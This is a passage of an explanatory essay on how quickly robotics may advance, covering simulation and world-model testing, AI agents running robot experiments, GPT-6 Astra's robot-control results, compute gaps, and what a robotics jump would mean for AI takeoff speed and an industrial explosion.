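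Xiao and colleagues saw this difference when they had three AI coding agents each write a program for a robot to push the T-shaped block. All three succeeded in simulation, but two failed on the real robot. In simulation, the same push had the same effect every time, while in the real world, friction and the robot's response to commands varied between trials and between robots.

The choice of simulator also matters. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in robotics, describes HARBOR, a system in which agents prepared the same four tasks in several simulators. Policies from three of the simulators succeeded in four to nine of ten real-world trials, while those from a fourth succeeded in at most two. The fourth simulator's policies had already done badly in simulation, mainly because the agents had trouble finding physics settings that gave stable control.

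In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence argue that simulated data alone can't prepare a model for the physical world. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion about testing, which is that simulation can rule out many bad ideas with little effort, but a policy that passes still needs real trials if its success depends on physical contact.

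### Can a world model replace a real trial?

A team can train a world model to predict what the cameras will show after each movement, instead of writing down the physics. To test a policy, the team gives it a starting image, feeds the movements it chooses into the world model, and shows the policy the predicted images in place of real ones. A person or another model then judges from the resulting video whether the policy completed the task.

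*GigaWorld-1* (2026) measures the quality of such a test by the correlation between real and predicted success across a set of policies:

ρ = Corr(*S*real, *S*wm)

*S*real is a policy's success rate on the real robot, and *S*wm is its success rate in the world model. A value of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

Some recent results are impressive. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 over 12 combinations of policy and task, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other world models. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the predicted rates differed from the real ones by an average of 2.4 percentage points. *DexTouch-WM* (2026) added touch, and its average correlation rose from 0.65 to 0.84 when the model learned from human touch recordings as well as robot data.

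World models most often err by making robot policies look more successful than they are. According to *DreamTrue* (2026), ordinary world models often show an object rising with the gripper after a grasp that missed. Its own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a simulator rather than real robots. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found that tasks were easier in its world models than in reality, though it made only five real attempts per policy and task. Training on failures reduced how much *ProWorld* overestimated weak policies, but its fitted line still gives a policy with a true success rate of 10% a score of about 19%.

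The same line puts policies with true rates of 98% and 99% less than one percentage point apart, a gap too small to distinguish from the model's other errors. A world model can therefore save many trials early on, when policies differ a lot, but is much less useful for confirming high reliability. Accuracy on one task also may not carry over to another. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared six world models on a humanoid sweeping up trash and collecting clothes, and found that which model was most accurate depended on the task and the kind of failure being predicted.

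Another use is to forecast which models are worth building. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters at Meta. These models predict a compressed description of the next images and plan by searching for movements whose predicted result matches a picture of the goal. A formula fitted to the models with up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the two larger ones. In simulated kitchens, models with lower prediction error also planned better, so a team could judge a new model partly from recordings before testing it on a robot.

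That link was weak when the robot had to reach around an obstacle, and smaller models often beat larger ones. The link became much stronger after Zholus and colleagues trained the models to predict further ahead from sharper images. On a real arm, success generally rose with model size, and the largest model succeeded at 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts.

It seems premature for Zholus and colleagues to call prediction error a reliable proxy for tests on real robots, because most of their evidence comes from simulation. That evidence also concerns how well RoboJEPA's own plans work, so it doesn't show that RoboJEPA can predict the success of a different policy, such as π0.5.

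### AI agents that run the experiments

*ENPIRE* is the clearest 2026 example of AI agents doing robotics research on real machines. People were involved mainly at the start, when they recorded a few minutes of successes and failures for each task. An agent used the recordings to write a program that recognises success. For the task with pins, the program combined the camera view with the gripper's height and the force on it. The agent also wrote a program to reset the scene, which people checked. Because the grippers' force was limited, a bad attempt would stall the robot instead of breaking it.

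After that, the agents worked without human help. They read papers, changed the training code, ran the robot and studied the results. In one run on the pin task they tried dozens of ideas, but a few accounted for most of the progress. The best, which kept the policy close to its demonstrations during practice, added 10.8 percentage points. Later ideas added about one point each. The agents then summarized what they had learned, and other agents used the summary to learn to insert a graphics card into a motherboard.

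Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99%, but the robot could make up to eight attempts in each trial. If attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded at only 44% of them would pass 99% of trials. For the pins, the agents aimed for 50 successful trials in a row, which would support a claim of about 94% reliability. Even that estimate is too high, because agents that test many versions and stop at the first good run will sometimes stop at one that succeeded by luck.

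Other systems need robots only for the final check. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an agent that improved a policy's training code and achieved an average success rate of 68% on four real tasks, compared with 51% for reference policies with matched budgets. Each task had only 10 or 18 trials, so some of that difference could be chance. Writing effective training code is also difficult. On three simulated tasks, training environments written by Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 ran without errors in nine out of ten attempts, but none produced a successful policy.

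Some robotics research needs no physical robot until the end. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an agent used four GPUs to work on four-legged walking in a simulator. In *SEAR* (2026), agents fine-tune π0.5 in simulation, evaluate it and decide what to try next. Agents can already do this kind of research as fast as their computers allow.

Nie and colleagues try to avoid retraining altogether. Their agent, based on GPT-6 Astra, turns a few demonstrations into separate skills that it can test and reuse without changing any model's weights. In principle, the team could repair the skill of holding a bowl and retest mainly the tasks that use it. The reported success rates, including 99.9% on the benchmark LIBERO, come from simulation, so the reduction in testing on real robots has yet to be measured.

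### How much faster could AI researchers make robotics?

Amdahl's law, from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a process:

speed-up = 1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*) / *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on work that doesn't speed up, and *s* is how many times faster the rest becomes. Suppose half of a research cycle is physical and AI does the other half ten times faster. The speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even if AI's half took no time, the cycle would be only twice as fast.

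Once AI has done this, about 91% of the remaining time is physical, so further progress depends on shortening the physical work. The next table starts from a ten-day cycle. It assumes that eight robots make the physical work 2.5 times faster, as they did for the whole search with the T-shaped block, and that simulation replaces 80% of real trials in negligible time.

| Change | Thinking and computing (days) | Physical work (days) | Speed-up |
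|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| AI thinks ten times faster | 0.5 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Faster thinking and eight robots | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Faster thinking and simulation | 0.5 | 1 | 6.7 |
| All three | 0.5 | 0.4 | 11 |

The even split is only an example. The physical share is probably close to zero for walking research in a simulator and very high for a durability test. The "thinking" half also includes training runs, which AI researchers can't speed up tenfold unless they find more efficient methods or get more chips.

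The most important objection to this calculation is that it holds the experiments fixed. Better researchers might choose more informative experiments or find ways to learn more from each trial. Physical Intelligence went from hundreds of attempts per round to 15 minutes of data in four months, though for a much narrower problem. An AI system that found several more improvements of that size could exceed the twofold limit without more robots.

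But better methods don't reduce the number of trials needed to verify the result. AI researchers could probably greatly speed up the early stages of robotics, when a policy fails half the time and 90 trials or a rough simulation will show whether a change helped. They would have less effect on the move from 99% to 99.9% success, because verifying that improvement takes thousands of real attempts.

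Robots could make those attempts while doing paid work. A thousand robots that each finish a task every two minutes would complete 30,000 tasks in an hour, enough to show 99.99% reliability if none failed. But customers would first have to accept an unproven robot, and a laundry owner may do that much sooner than a family whose robot handles hot oil.

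## Would robots catch up in a jump or step by step?

Robots could catch up suddenly in ability, reliability or use, and one jump could happen years before the next. A jump in ability might let a laboratory robot clear tables it has never seen, though only in half its attempts. A jump in reliability might take a robot that already clears tables from failing one time in ten to failing one time in a thousand. A jump in use might take households from owning hardly any such robots to owning millions. The slow physical testing that reliable robots need is mainly an obstacle to jumps in reliability and use.

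### The compute gap

One argument for a jump is that robot models train with far less computing power than is available. In Epoch AI's dataset, the largest manipulation models typically use about 1% of the training compute of frontier models, the most advanced AI models in other fields. This suggests a compute overhang, meaning existing computing power that could go to robotics once another obstacle disappears. If someone found a way to learn movements from ordinary video, for example, a developer could train a robot model with a hundred times as much compute without waiting for more chips. Much of the world's supply is also outside the leading laboratories, as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to an analysis by Josh You listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page.

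The size of the gap in years depends on how fast frontier compute grows:

years = ln(gap) / ln(growth per year)

If training compute grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold gap equals ln 100 / ln 5, or about 2.9 years of growth. Fivefold may be slightly high. Epoch AI's data imply growth of about 4.2 times a year from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025, which would make the gap 3.2 years.

The 1% figure is typical, but the gap was larger for some well-known robot models in 2025. The next table compares them with Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in training.

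| Robot model | Training operations | Gap to Grok 4 | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 860 times | 4.2 |
| Helix | 8.8 × 10²² | 5,700 times | 5.4 |
| π0.5 | 6.1 × 10²² | 8,200 times | 5.6 |

Closing a gap of this size in one training run would be a jump equal to roughly three to six years of growth in compute. Robots' abilities might improve by more or less than that suggests, because nobody knows how much a hundred times more compute would help.

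The gap wasn't closing as of mid-2025, when the dataset ends. Epoch AI's trend line for the leading manipulation models rises about 4.5-fold a year from 2018 to 2025, roughly as fast as the frontier. GEN-1, π0.7 and Helix 2.5 came later, so the current gap may be different.

Some of the compute in the dataset also comes from language models that robot systems are built on. PaLM-SayCan, a Google robot system from August 2022, is listed at 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, the same as the language model PaLM, because PaLM is part of it. PaLM only chose which skill the robot should use next, and separate policies controlled the movements. Robotics therefore had almost no compute gap in 2022 by this measure, but a robot system trained with a huge amount of compute can still be clumsy if hardly any of it went into learning to move.

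### Why developers haven't used more compute

Epoch AI itself draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the gap, that a lack of compute doesn't seem to be holding manipulation back. Developers could buy more compute, and presumably would if that were enough to make robots work.

Training a robot model may take far less computation than training a large language model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of data. A developer with half a million hours of recordings, as Generalist has, would have about 4.6 trillion tokens if each second became ten images of 256 tokens. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on all of them once would take about 4 × 10²³ operations, less than a thousandth of the total used to train Grok 4.

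Research on language models suggests that the best way to use a hundred times more compute is to make both the dataset and the model about ten times larger. Generalist was collecting 10,000 hours of data a week in late 2025. At that rate the extra 4.5 million hours would take almost nine years, or a little under three if the rate doubled every year. The model would have 140 billion parameters, and DreamZero, which has 14 billion, already runs too slowly on the best computer a robot can carry. A developer could run the larger model in a data centre or use it to train a smaller one, but either adds work and may lose some of the benefit.

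A compute overhang probably exists, but it can't produce a jump until something else changes. The most likely changes are a better way to learn from human video, simulators accurate enough to replace much of the physical practice, or a model that learned what it needs from data unrelated to robots. The third has recently become much more plausible.

### Sudden usefulness from steady progress

Robots could suddenly become useful without a break in any trend. Suppose a chore has 20 steps and a robot's failure rate per step halves every year, from 20% to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%. Its chance of finishing the chore rises from 1% to 12%, 36%, 60% and 78%. Engineers would see steady improvement, but a customer who tried the robot only in the first and fourth years would see it go from useless to usually working.

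Other thresholds may mark real jumps in ability. Training on human video barely helped Physical Intelligence's models until their pretraining included enough varied robot data, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have missed the later gains. But the benefit grew as that data became more varied, so even this change may look abrupt only to someone who compares just the first and last models.

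### From robot dogs to robot arms

The third argument for a jump is that general AI models could learn to operate robots themselves. In a Substack essay, ameliakmichael argues that this would let robotics bypass its own scaling laws. Once a robot's vision-language model can recognise objects and understand instructions, a better one adds little, so new frontier models have usually made little difference to robots. But above some level of ability, a frontier model might control a robot directly, supervise a faster policy, build realistic simulators, or work out the missing movements in existing video. Robotics could then improve soon after the release of a general model, with little new robot data.

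Early tests gave only modest support to this idea. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, October 2025) put language models in charge of a wheeled robot that had to help deliver butter in an office. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. Clumsy movements can't explain the failures, because the test left out low-level control and the models only had to choose commands such as rotating, taking a picture or driving to a given position.

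The next month, Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) described an experiment in which eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, tried to make four-legged robots fetch beach balls. The team of four that could use Claude, the company's AI model, took about half as long on the tasks that both teams finished. Much of its advantage came from connecting a computer to the robot and reading its sensors. Neither team got a robot to fetch the ball by itself. The sample was only two teams on one day, but Anthropic concluded that robotics was an area in which "there might be abrupt improvement".

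Claude Opus 4.1, the model used in that experiment, couldn't do the work alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, Opus 4.7 took less than 10 minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without.

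That is a large jump, but mostly in programming. The model still couldn't nudge the ball back to its starting point, which requires detecting that the ball has rolled off course and adjusting the next push. People could do this with a handheld controller after some practice.

A broader test, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026), examined programming and control separately. It gave AI models several ways to operate the same robots, mostly in simulation. When the models moved an arm directly, telling the gripper where to go after each set of images, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks. They did much better when they supervised a pretrained vision-language-action model, although the combination did worse on average than the pretrained model alone. The strongest general models helped only with tasks the pretrained model couldn't do.

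Legged robots were harder still. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor, even though the simulator paused while the model computed its response. Balancing in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. They would have to be at least 200 times faster, so a general model is very unlikely to balance a humanoid by itself soon. It doesn't need to, since small, fast policies already balance humanoids well.

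Models that write programs to control robots rely on ready-made functions. *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 such models and found that they succeeded less often as functions for tasks like recognising and grasping objects were taken away. So in the spring and summer of 2026, general models could direct a robot that already had the skills to move, but were poor at producing the movements themselves.

### The results with GPT-6 Astra

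OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did far better. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) compared it with 40 published robot policies on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Astra came first, with an average success rate of 22.5%. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 0.9% on the same tasks. Specialised policies did better than Astra in two of the five task categories.

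Stanford researchers found a similar break in *VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026). In their system, an AI agent uses a robot as it would use design software. It takes a picture of the scene, moves a virtual gripper over it, checks from other angles whether the gripper is in the right place, and only then sends the real gripper there. None of the models had extra training for robots. The team ran each one ten times on six simulated tasks, from opening a drawer to fitting a square nut on a peg.

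| Agent and model | Success with the virtual gripper |
|---|---|
| Codex, Terra 5.6 | 38% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 43% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 65% |
| Codex, Sol 5.6 | 73% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | 85% |
| Codex, Astra 6 | 100% |

These scores rise fairly smoothly from one model to the next. But when Hu and colleagues took away the virtual gripper and had the models send positions straight to the robot, Astra still succeeded 93% of the time, while all the others did poorly. Whether progress looks sudden can therefore depend on how much help a model gets. Models had been improving steadily for some time with good tools, but the improvement didn't show without them until Astra.

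In tests on a real mobile robot, Astra also completed 24 of 25 attempts to turn on a lamp by its chain, put a toy in a drawer, fold a towel, wipe a table or open a basket. Twenty-five attempts are too few to show high reliability, because a robot with a true success rate of 83% would do at least this well about one time in twenty. Still, the tasks were new to the model, and the robot and furniture started in different places each time.

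In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of Astra's failures, examining individual movements across 12 sets of tasks, most of them simulated. For most tasks, they had Astra state the purpose of each movement beforehand, such as gripping the bowl's rim, and then judged whether the movement achieved it. Only 0.2% of failed movements involved the wrong object, category or order. Poor grasps were the most common problem in general manipulation, and three in five of them failed as the gripper closed, often because it was slightly too high or too far to one side.

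Astra was good at recovering from failed movements. It eventually corrected 58% of them, and half of its successful attempts included at least one. Recovery matters for long chores, where a single uncorrected error can ruin everything that follows. But Astra corrected only about a third of its failures in precise alignment, and more attempts didn't help. When inserting a connector, it usually reached the socket but couldn't fit the connector in by sight.

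Astra also did most of the judging of whether movements succeeded, and its answers matched human labels 79% of the time. Agreement rose above 90% after people reviewed the disagreements and accepted many of Astra's answers, though seeing those answers may have influenced them.

These studies all measure one model within a few months of its release. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) warns that each covers only particular benchmarks or settings and so gives "only a partial account" of what Astra can do. The studies also can't show where Astra's abilities came from. Anthropic says that Claude's progress came from general scaling rather than a concerted effort on robotics, but OpenAI may have included robot data in Astra's training.

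### What a slow but capable model can do

Even if Astra is a jump in ability, its cost and speed still limit its use. Hu and colleagues report a cost of a few dollars per success on most tasks. They allowed up to an hour for each attempt, though most took far less. At $3 a task, a household that asked for ten tasks a day would pay about $11,000 a year on top of the price of the robot. Astra also responds far too slowly to catch a falling glass.

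Dividing the work between a general model and a pretrained robot policy may solve much of this. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra worked with π0.5, a policy that had trained on the RoboDojo tasks and supplied about 86% of the movements. Together they succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts. Astra alone succeeded in 13 of the same 50, and π0.5's published results imply a success rate of about 16% on that mix of tasks. In a July study, the best general models had made a pretrained policy slightly worse. The two studies used different tasks, but the comparison suggests that supervision by a general model has started to help.

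Slow models could also help train faster ones. Hu and colleagues suggest using theirs to generate demonstrations for a fast policy, or to put objects back between attempts when a robot practises. Both would replace human work that now limits robotics. If a general model can do a new task even slowly, a developer could have 100 robots attempt it overnight, record the results, and by the next week train a fast policy that is cheap to run on the successful attempts. Nobody has yet shown this working at scale, and the policy would inherit the model's weakness at aligning objects precisely. But this is the most convincing way for a jump in general AI to become a jump in robotics as a whole.

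### The case for gradual progress

In the studies of robot data, performance mostly improved smoothly, with no sudden leap at any size. Each additional nine of reliability also takes about ten times as many trials to verify. Astra's results don't change either point. Its 22% success rate on RoboDojo surprised researchers, but it is far below what a factory would accept.

Heavy investment is another reason to expect gradual progress. Large jumps are more likely in neglected fields, where a single well-funded team can make many easy improvements at once. Robotics has had plenty of money since about 2024, and dozens of companies are trying the obvious ideas. A breakthrough at one of them would probably put it only slightly ahead of its rivals.

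Competition among robotics companies can't smooth out improvements that come from outside the field, as the biggest surprise of 2026 did. This weakens the argument that competition will make progress gradual. The argument is stronger for reliability and use, which depend on durable hands, safety checks, repairs and adapting software to each type of robot. A company can't solve so many separate problems by releasing a model.

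ameliakmichael adds two cautions of her own to the leapfrog argument. Good robots may simply need more physical data than any general model can do without, and the fact that coding agents hadn't already transformed robotics was some evidence for this. Or ordinary robot models may improve so quickly that help from frontier models hardly matters, in which case progress could be fast without being sudden.

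### The self-driving precedent

Self-driving cars are the best-known example of a long delay between a demonstration and a service. In 1995 a car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while people worked the pedals. In 2005 five driverless vehicles finished a desert race of about 210 km. Google started its project in 2009, and in 2015 one of its cars carried a blind man through Austin with nobody else on board. In October 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in part of the Phoenix area.

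So a public service came a quarter of a century after the first of these demonstrations, and five years after even the ride in Austin. Growth was then much faster. Waymo reported 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 400,000 a week in February 2026, a doubling about every seven months. At that point it was still operating in only six US metropolitan areas.

Self-driving cars are the strongest precedent for robots that can hurt people. American drivers cover roughly 80 million miles for every death on the road, so a car that makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 miles may impress in a demonstration but is unacceptable in a commercial service. A robot that could spill hot oil or drop a cup of glass beads near a toddler would face similar standards. But a robot that folds one towel in a hundred badly is already good enough for some laundries, so that job may not require the last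 and slowest stage of development that self-driving did.

In another way, robots have a harder problem than driving systems. A driving system does one task, using the same controls each time, on roads built for cars. A household robot needs hundreds of skills, and its maker may have to prove each one safe. I would be surprised if they all became reliable at the same time.

 Tidying and laundry will probably come first, and cooking and care much later.

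### The "ChatGPT moment" dispute

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2025 that the "ChatGPT moment" for general robotics was close, and in January 2026 that it had arrived for physical AI. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every robotics company, so he has an interest in people believing this. Two prominent roboticists, Rodney Brooks and Ken Goldberg, disagreed in essays published in 2025. Brooks argued that video leaves out touch, and Goldberg that robots have too little data. Both wrote before the Astra results. Those results weaken the claim that a model needs large amounts of robot data to do simple tasks, but they leave Brooks's point about touch largely intact.

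The two sides often mean different things by a "ChatGPT moment." ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was mainly a jump in use. OpenAI had already offered similar models to programmers, but now anyone with a web browser could try one within a minute. Use of robots can't jump in quite the same way, because each new user needs a robot. GPT-3 may be the better comparison. In May 2020 it could attempt many tasks from a few examples but was too unreliable for most purposes, and ChatGPT followed two and a half years later. Astra's performance with robot arms looks more like GPT-3 than ChatGPT.

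It would also be hard to tell whether such a jump had happened. itcanthink points out in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* that robotics has many benchmarks but few rankings that anyone keeps up to date, and no equivalent of the public contests in which users compare chatbots. Without a series of scores on the same test, people watching a striking video can mistake an ordinary improvement for a jump, or a jump for an ordinary improvement.

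### What forecasters have expected

Forecasts for robots have erred in both directions. Hans Moravec expected robots that could cook gourmet meals by about 2010. In a 2016 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median forecast was that a machine would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker in about six years. By early 2026, robots still couldn't do this with the full range of clothes. But robots had initial solutions to several of Benjie Holson's household challenges within three months.

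In September 2025 Brooks predicted that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away, which is the clearest current forecast of slow progress. Investment banks expect the humanoid market to become much larger, but not soon. In 2024 Goldman Sachs predicted a market of $38 billion in 2035, more than six times its previous estimate. In 2025 Morgan Stanley predicted about a billion humanoids by 2050, with fairly slow adoption until the mid-2030s.

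These forecasts are mostly about the use of robots, so a jump in what robots can do in the laboratory wouldn't contradict them. The sixfold revision is also a reason to give them little weight as evidence. Forecasts about a named task with a stated speed and success rate deserve the most weight, but there are few of them.

### What to watch until late 2028

The next two years should provide much better evidence, especially if researchers keep running the same tests on each new model.

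| What to watch | Would favour a jump | Would favour gradual progress |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks new to the robot, scored by outsiders | One release takes success from under 30% to over 80% | Each release adds a few points |
| Robot models trained with near-frontier compute | Success far above the earlier scaling curve | Success on the curve, or no developer finds such a run worthwhile |
| Fast policies trained on demonstrations by general models | They match policies trained on human teleoperation | Each new task still needs human recordings |
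| Precise insertion and other work by touch | General models improve as quickly as they did at picking things up | Alignment stays poor while everything else improves |
| Human interventions at customers' sites | A tenfold fall within a year across many tasks | A slow fall, one task at a time |
| Paid household work without remote operators | Rapid growth across many homes and chores | A few chores in a few cities, as with robotaxis |

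The first four rows cover ability, the fifth covers reliability, and the last covers use. If the first four jumped while the others barely changed, robotics would resemble self-driving cars after 2015. The row on demonstrations may be the most informative, because it shows whether general models can remove the need for human recordings. That need has held robotics back more than a shortage of compute has.

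## What would a sudden jump in robotics mean for takeoff speed?

If a new model let robots clear nearly every unfamiliar table instead of one in five, that would probably change expectations about the rest of AI only a little. It could change the economy enormously, but only after factories had built many millions of the robots.

### The jump as evidence

In his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that takeoff will probably be gradual, because before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the economy. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even that slow takeoff means growth of about 19% a year, several times today's rate. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's account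 of a later debate, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Christiano, too, thinks big jumps are more likely in neglected fields. If robots suddenly improved because someone applied existing methods and spare computing power to them, that would fit his view. It would show that robotics had room for easy gains, but it would be weak evidence about software or AI research, where developers already use the best methods and as much computing power as they can get.

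Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano's opponent in the debate, replied that a small change in a design can have a huge effect. For example, a small change can push a nuclear pile past the critical point, where it sustains a chain reaction. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but only humans have built spacecraft. He also expects regulation and slow institutions to keep economic growth near its old trend until AI is powerful enough to get around them, in which case Christiano's test would give no warning.

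Since a robotics jump is possible on both views, it should change someone's mind only to the extent that one view makes it more likely:

new odds = old odds × P(jump | fast takeoff) / P(jump | slow takeoff)

Suppose the chance of fast takeoff is one in three, which is odds of 0.5. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a robotics jump has a 50% chance of happening if takeoff will be fast and a 40% chance if it will be slow. The likelihood ratio is then 1.25, so a jump would raise the odds to 0.625 and the probability of fast takeoff from 33% to 38%. A jump in a field that already had the best methods and plenty of money would be stronger evidence. If that jump had a 30% chance under fast takeoff and a 10% chance under slow takeoff, the ratio would be 3 and the probability would rise from 33% to 60%.

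The cause of the jump therefore matters more than its size. GPT-6 Astra's results with robot arms are more informative about takeoff speed than a jump from extra computing power would be, because a general model seems to have crossed a threshold in a field outside its main purpose. They would be less informative if OpenAI turned out to have trained it on a lot of robot data.

### Where robots would speed things up

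Because a software intelligence explosion needs no robots, a robotics jump would barely affect how one started.

Robots become important once software has gotten most of what it can out of existing chips. More computing power then requires new chip factories, data centres and power stations, which people now build and maintain. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect physical growth to speed up AI by rapidly increasing the supply of energy and computing power. They add that some technologies may not advance faster until there is more equipment for experiments. Robots could run a biology laboratory all night, but the cells would not grow any faster.

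The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise economic growth even if people still did the research, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. Fully automating production would require robots for manual work, but it would also require automating office work.

### Robots first or AI research first?

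Davidson and Hadshar expect AI systems to take over AI research before robots take over physical work. Research involves a narrower range of tasks, people have left far more records of how they do it, and it avoids the complications of the physical world. The technology behind AI systems also improves faster than robots do. They estimate that robots become twice as cost-effective every one to four years, compared with about every two years for AI chips and every year or less for algorithms. Gains from chips and algorithms multiply, so their combined cost-effectiveness doubles roughly every eight months.

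AI software can also be copied faster than robots can be built. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it finishes training, whereas a company with a perfect humanoid design would need years to build millions of robots.

A robotics jump in the next few years could reverse this order, with large effects on what happens afterwards.

| | Capable robots come first | Automated AI research comes first |
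|---|---|---|
| Economy before AI takes over research | Already growing faster because of robots | May look almost normal |
| Robots available at that point | Perhaps millions, with factories and suppliers | Perhaps tens of thousands |
| Who does the new physical work | Mostly robots | Mostly people, directed by AI |
| What slows physical growth | Energy, materials and construction | Those, plus developing and building the robots |

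If robots came first, governments would see the economy change before AI research sped up. But the later stages of takeoff could be faster, because AI systems would already have factories and robots to direct.

If AI research were automated before robotics caught up, physical testing would still limit how fast the new AI researchers could improve robots. They might produce a jump in robotics early on, but they would then have a very good robot control policy and hardly any robots to run it.

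The most abrupt change could come if companies had already sold millions of similar robots with mediocre software. A new control policy could then make the whole fleet much more capable within days.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar divide an industrial explosion into three stages: AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology.

AI-directed human labour needs no advance in robotics. Workers could wear phones with cameras and microphones, and AI systems could watch what they do, give them advice in real time and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain in physical output by multiplying three factors:

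2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or about 10

The factor for better workers comes from studies of how much output varies among people in the same, mostly manual, jobs. A worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 times the average in one study and 1.9 times in another. Firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. Davidson and Hadshar also think office workers who switched to manual work could easily double output.

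The total is probably too high. Good firms are partly good because they have good workers and equipment, so multiplying the factors counts some of the same advantage twice. Twice as many builders also won't put up twice as many buildings unless they have more cranes and cement. With 1.5 for workers, 1.7 for firms and 1.5 for the larger workforce, the gain is a factor of about 3.8. That is still equal to about 45 years of growth at 3% a year, but it happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

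A sudden jump in robotics would matter less than it first seems, because AI could raise physical output a good deal by directing people, even if robots stayed clumsy. The jump would shorten the stage in which AI relies on human workers, or might make it unnecessary.

In the second stage, robots and other machines do all the physical work, including making more robots. Different factories could together reproduce the whole system, so no single robot has to copy itself. For example, one factory might make motors and another might make the machines that wind them.

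The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with today's physical technology and plenty of AI labour, the first doubling would take about a year. In one of their appendices, they instead conclude that early doublings would take "a few years", and note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. The longer estimate seems safer because it has precedents.

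The number of robots would then double faster as they became cheaper to make. In other industries, production typically has to double between one and five times before costs halve, and the average across the whole economy is three times. If robots follow that average, their growth rate doubles after every three doublings in number. The first three doublings would take a year each, the next three would take six months each, and the final three would take three months each. All nine would take five and a quarter years, or ten and a half if the first three took two years each.

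In the third stage, nanotechnology, extremely small machines build almost any structure that physics allows. Small things can copy themselves quickly. Fruit flies, for example, can double their numbers in days, and Davidson and Hadshar take this as a sign that the number of machines could eventually double in days or weeks.

They also extend the cost curves until the Earth has 10¹⁴ humanoids, about a billion times as many as people have built so far. That many could run on 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The resulting doubling times range from a few days to less than a second. The shortest is absurd, so the curves probably can't be trusted that far. In any case, a robotics jump in the 2020s would mainly affect when the second stage begins.

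### Binder's model of a self-copying economy

Binder assumes, more conservatively, that production methods stay as they were in 2017, and asks how fast the economy could grow if AI and robots replaced every worker.

His series of technical posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. It also uses data on what machines and buildings each industry owns, how fast they wear out and how many hours a week factories run. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method, input-output analysis, in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points.

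If people consume nothing and the economy reinvests everything, its output has three uses:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *B* (d*x*/d*t*)

- *x* is the list of every industry's yearly output.
- *A* gives the materials and services that each industry uses up per dollar of output.
- *D* gives the spending needed to replace worn-out machines and buildings.
- *B* gives the machines and buildings an industry must own for each dollar of yearly output.
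- d*x*/d*t* is how fast output is growing.

The fastest steady growth rate, *g*, is the highest rate at which every industry can grow together. With only one industry, it would be

*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) / *b*

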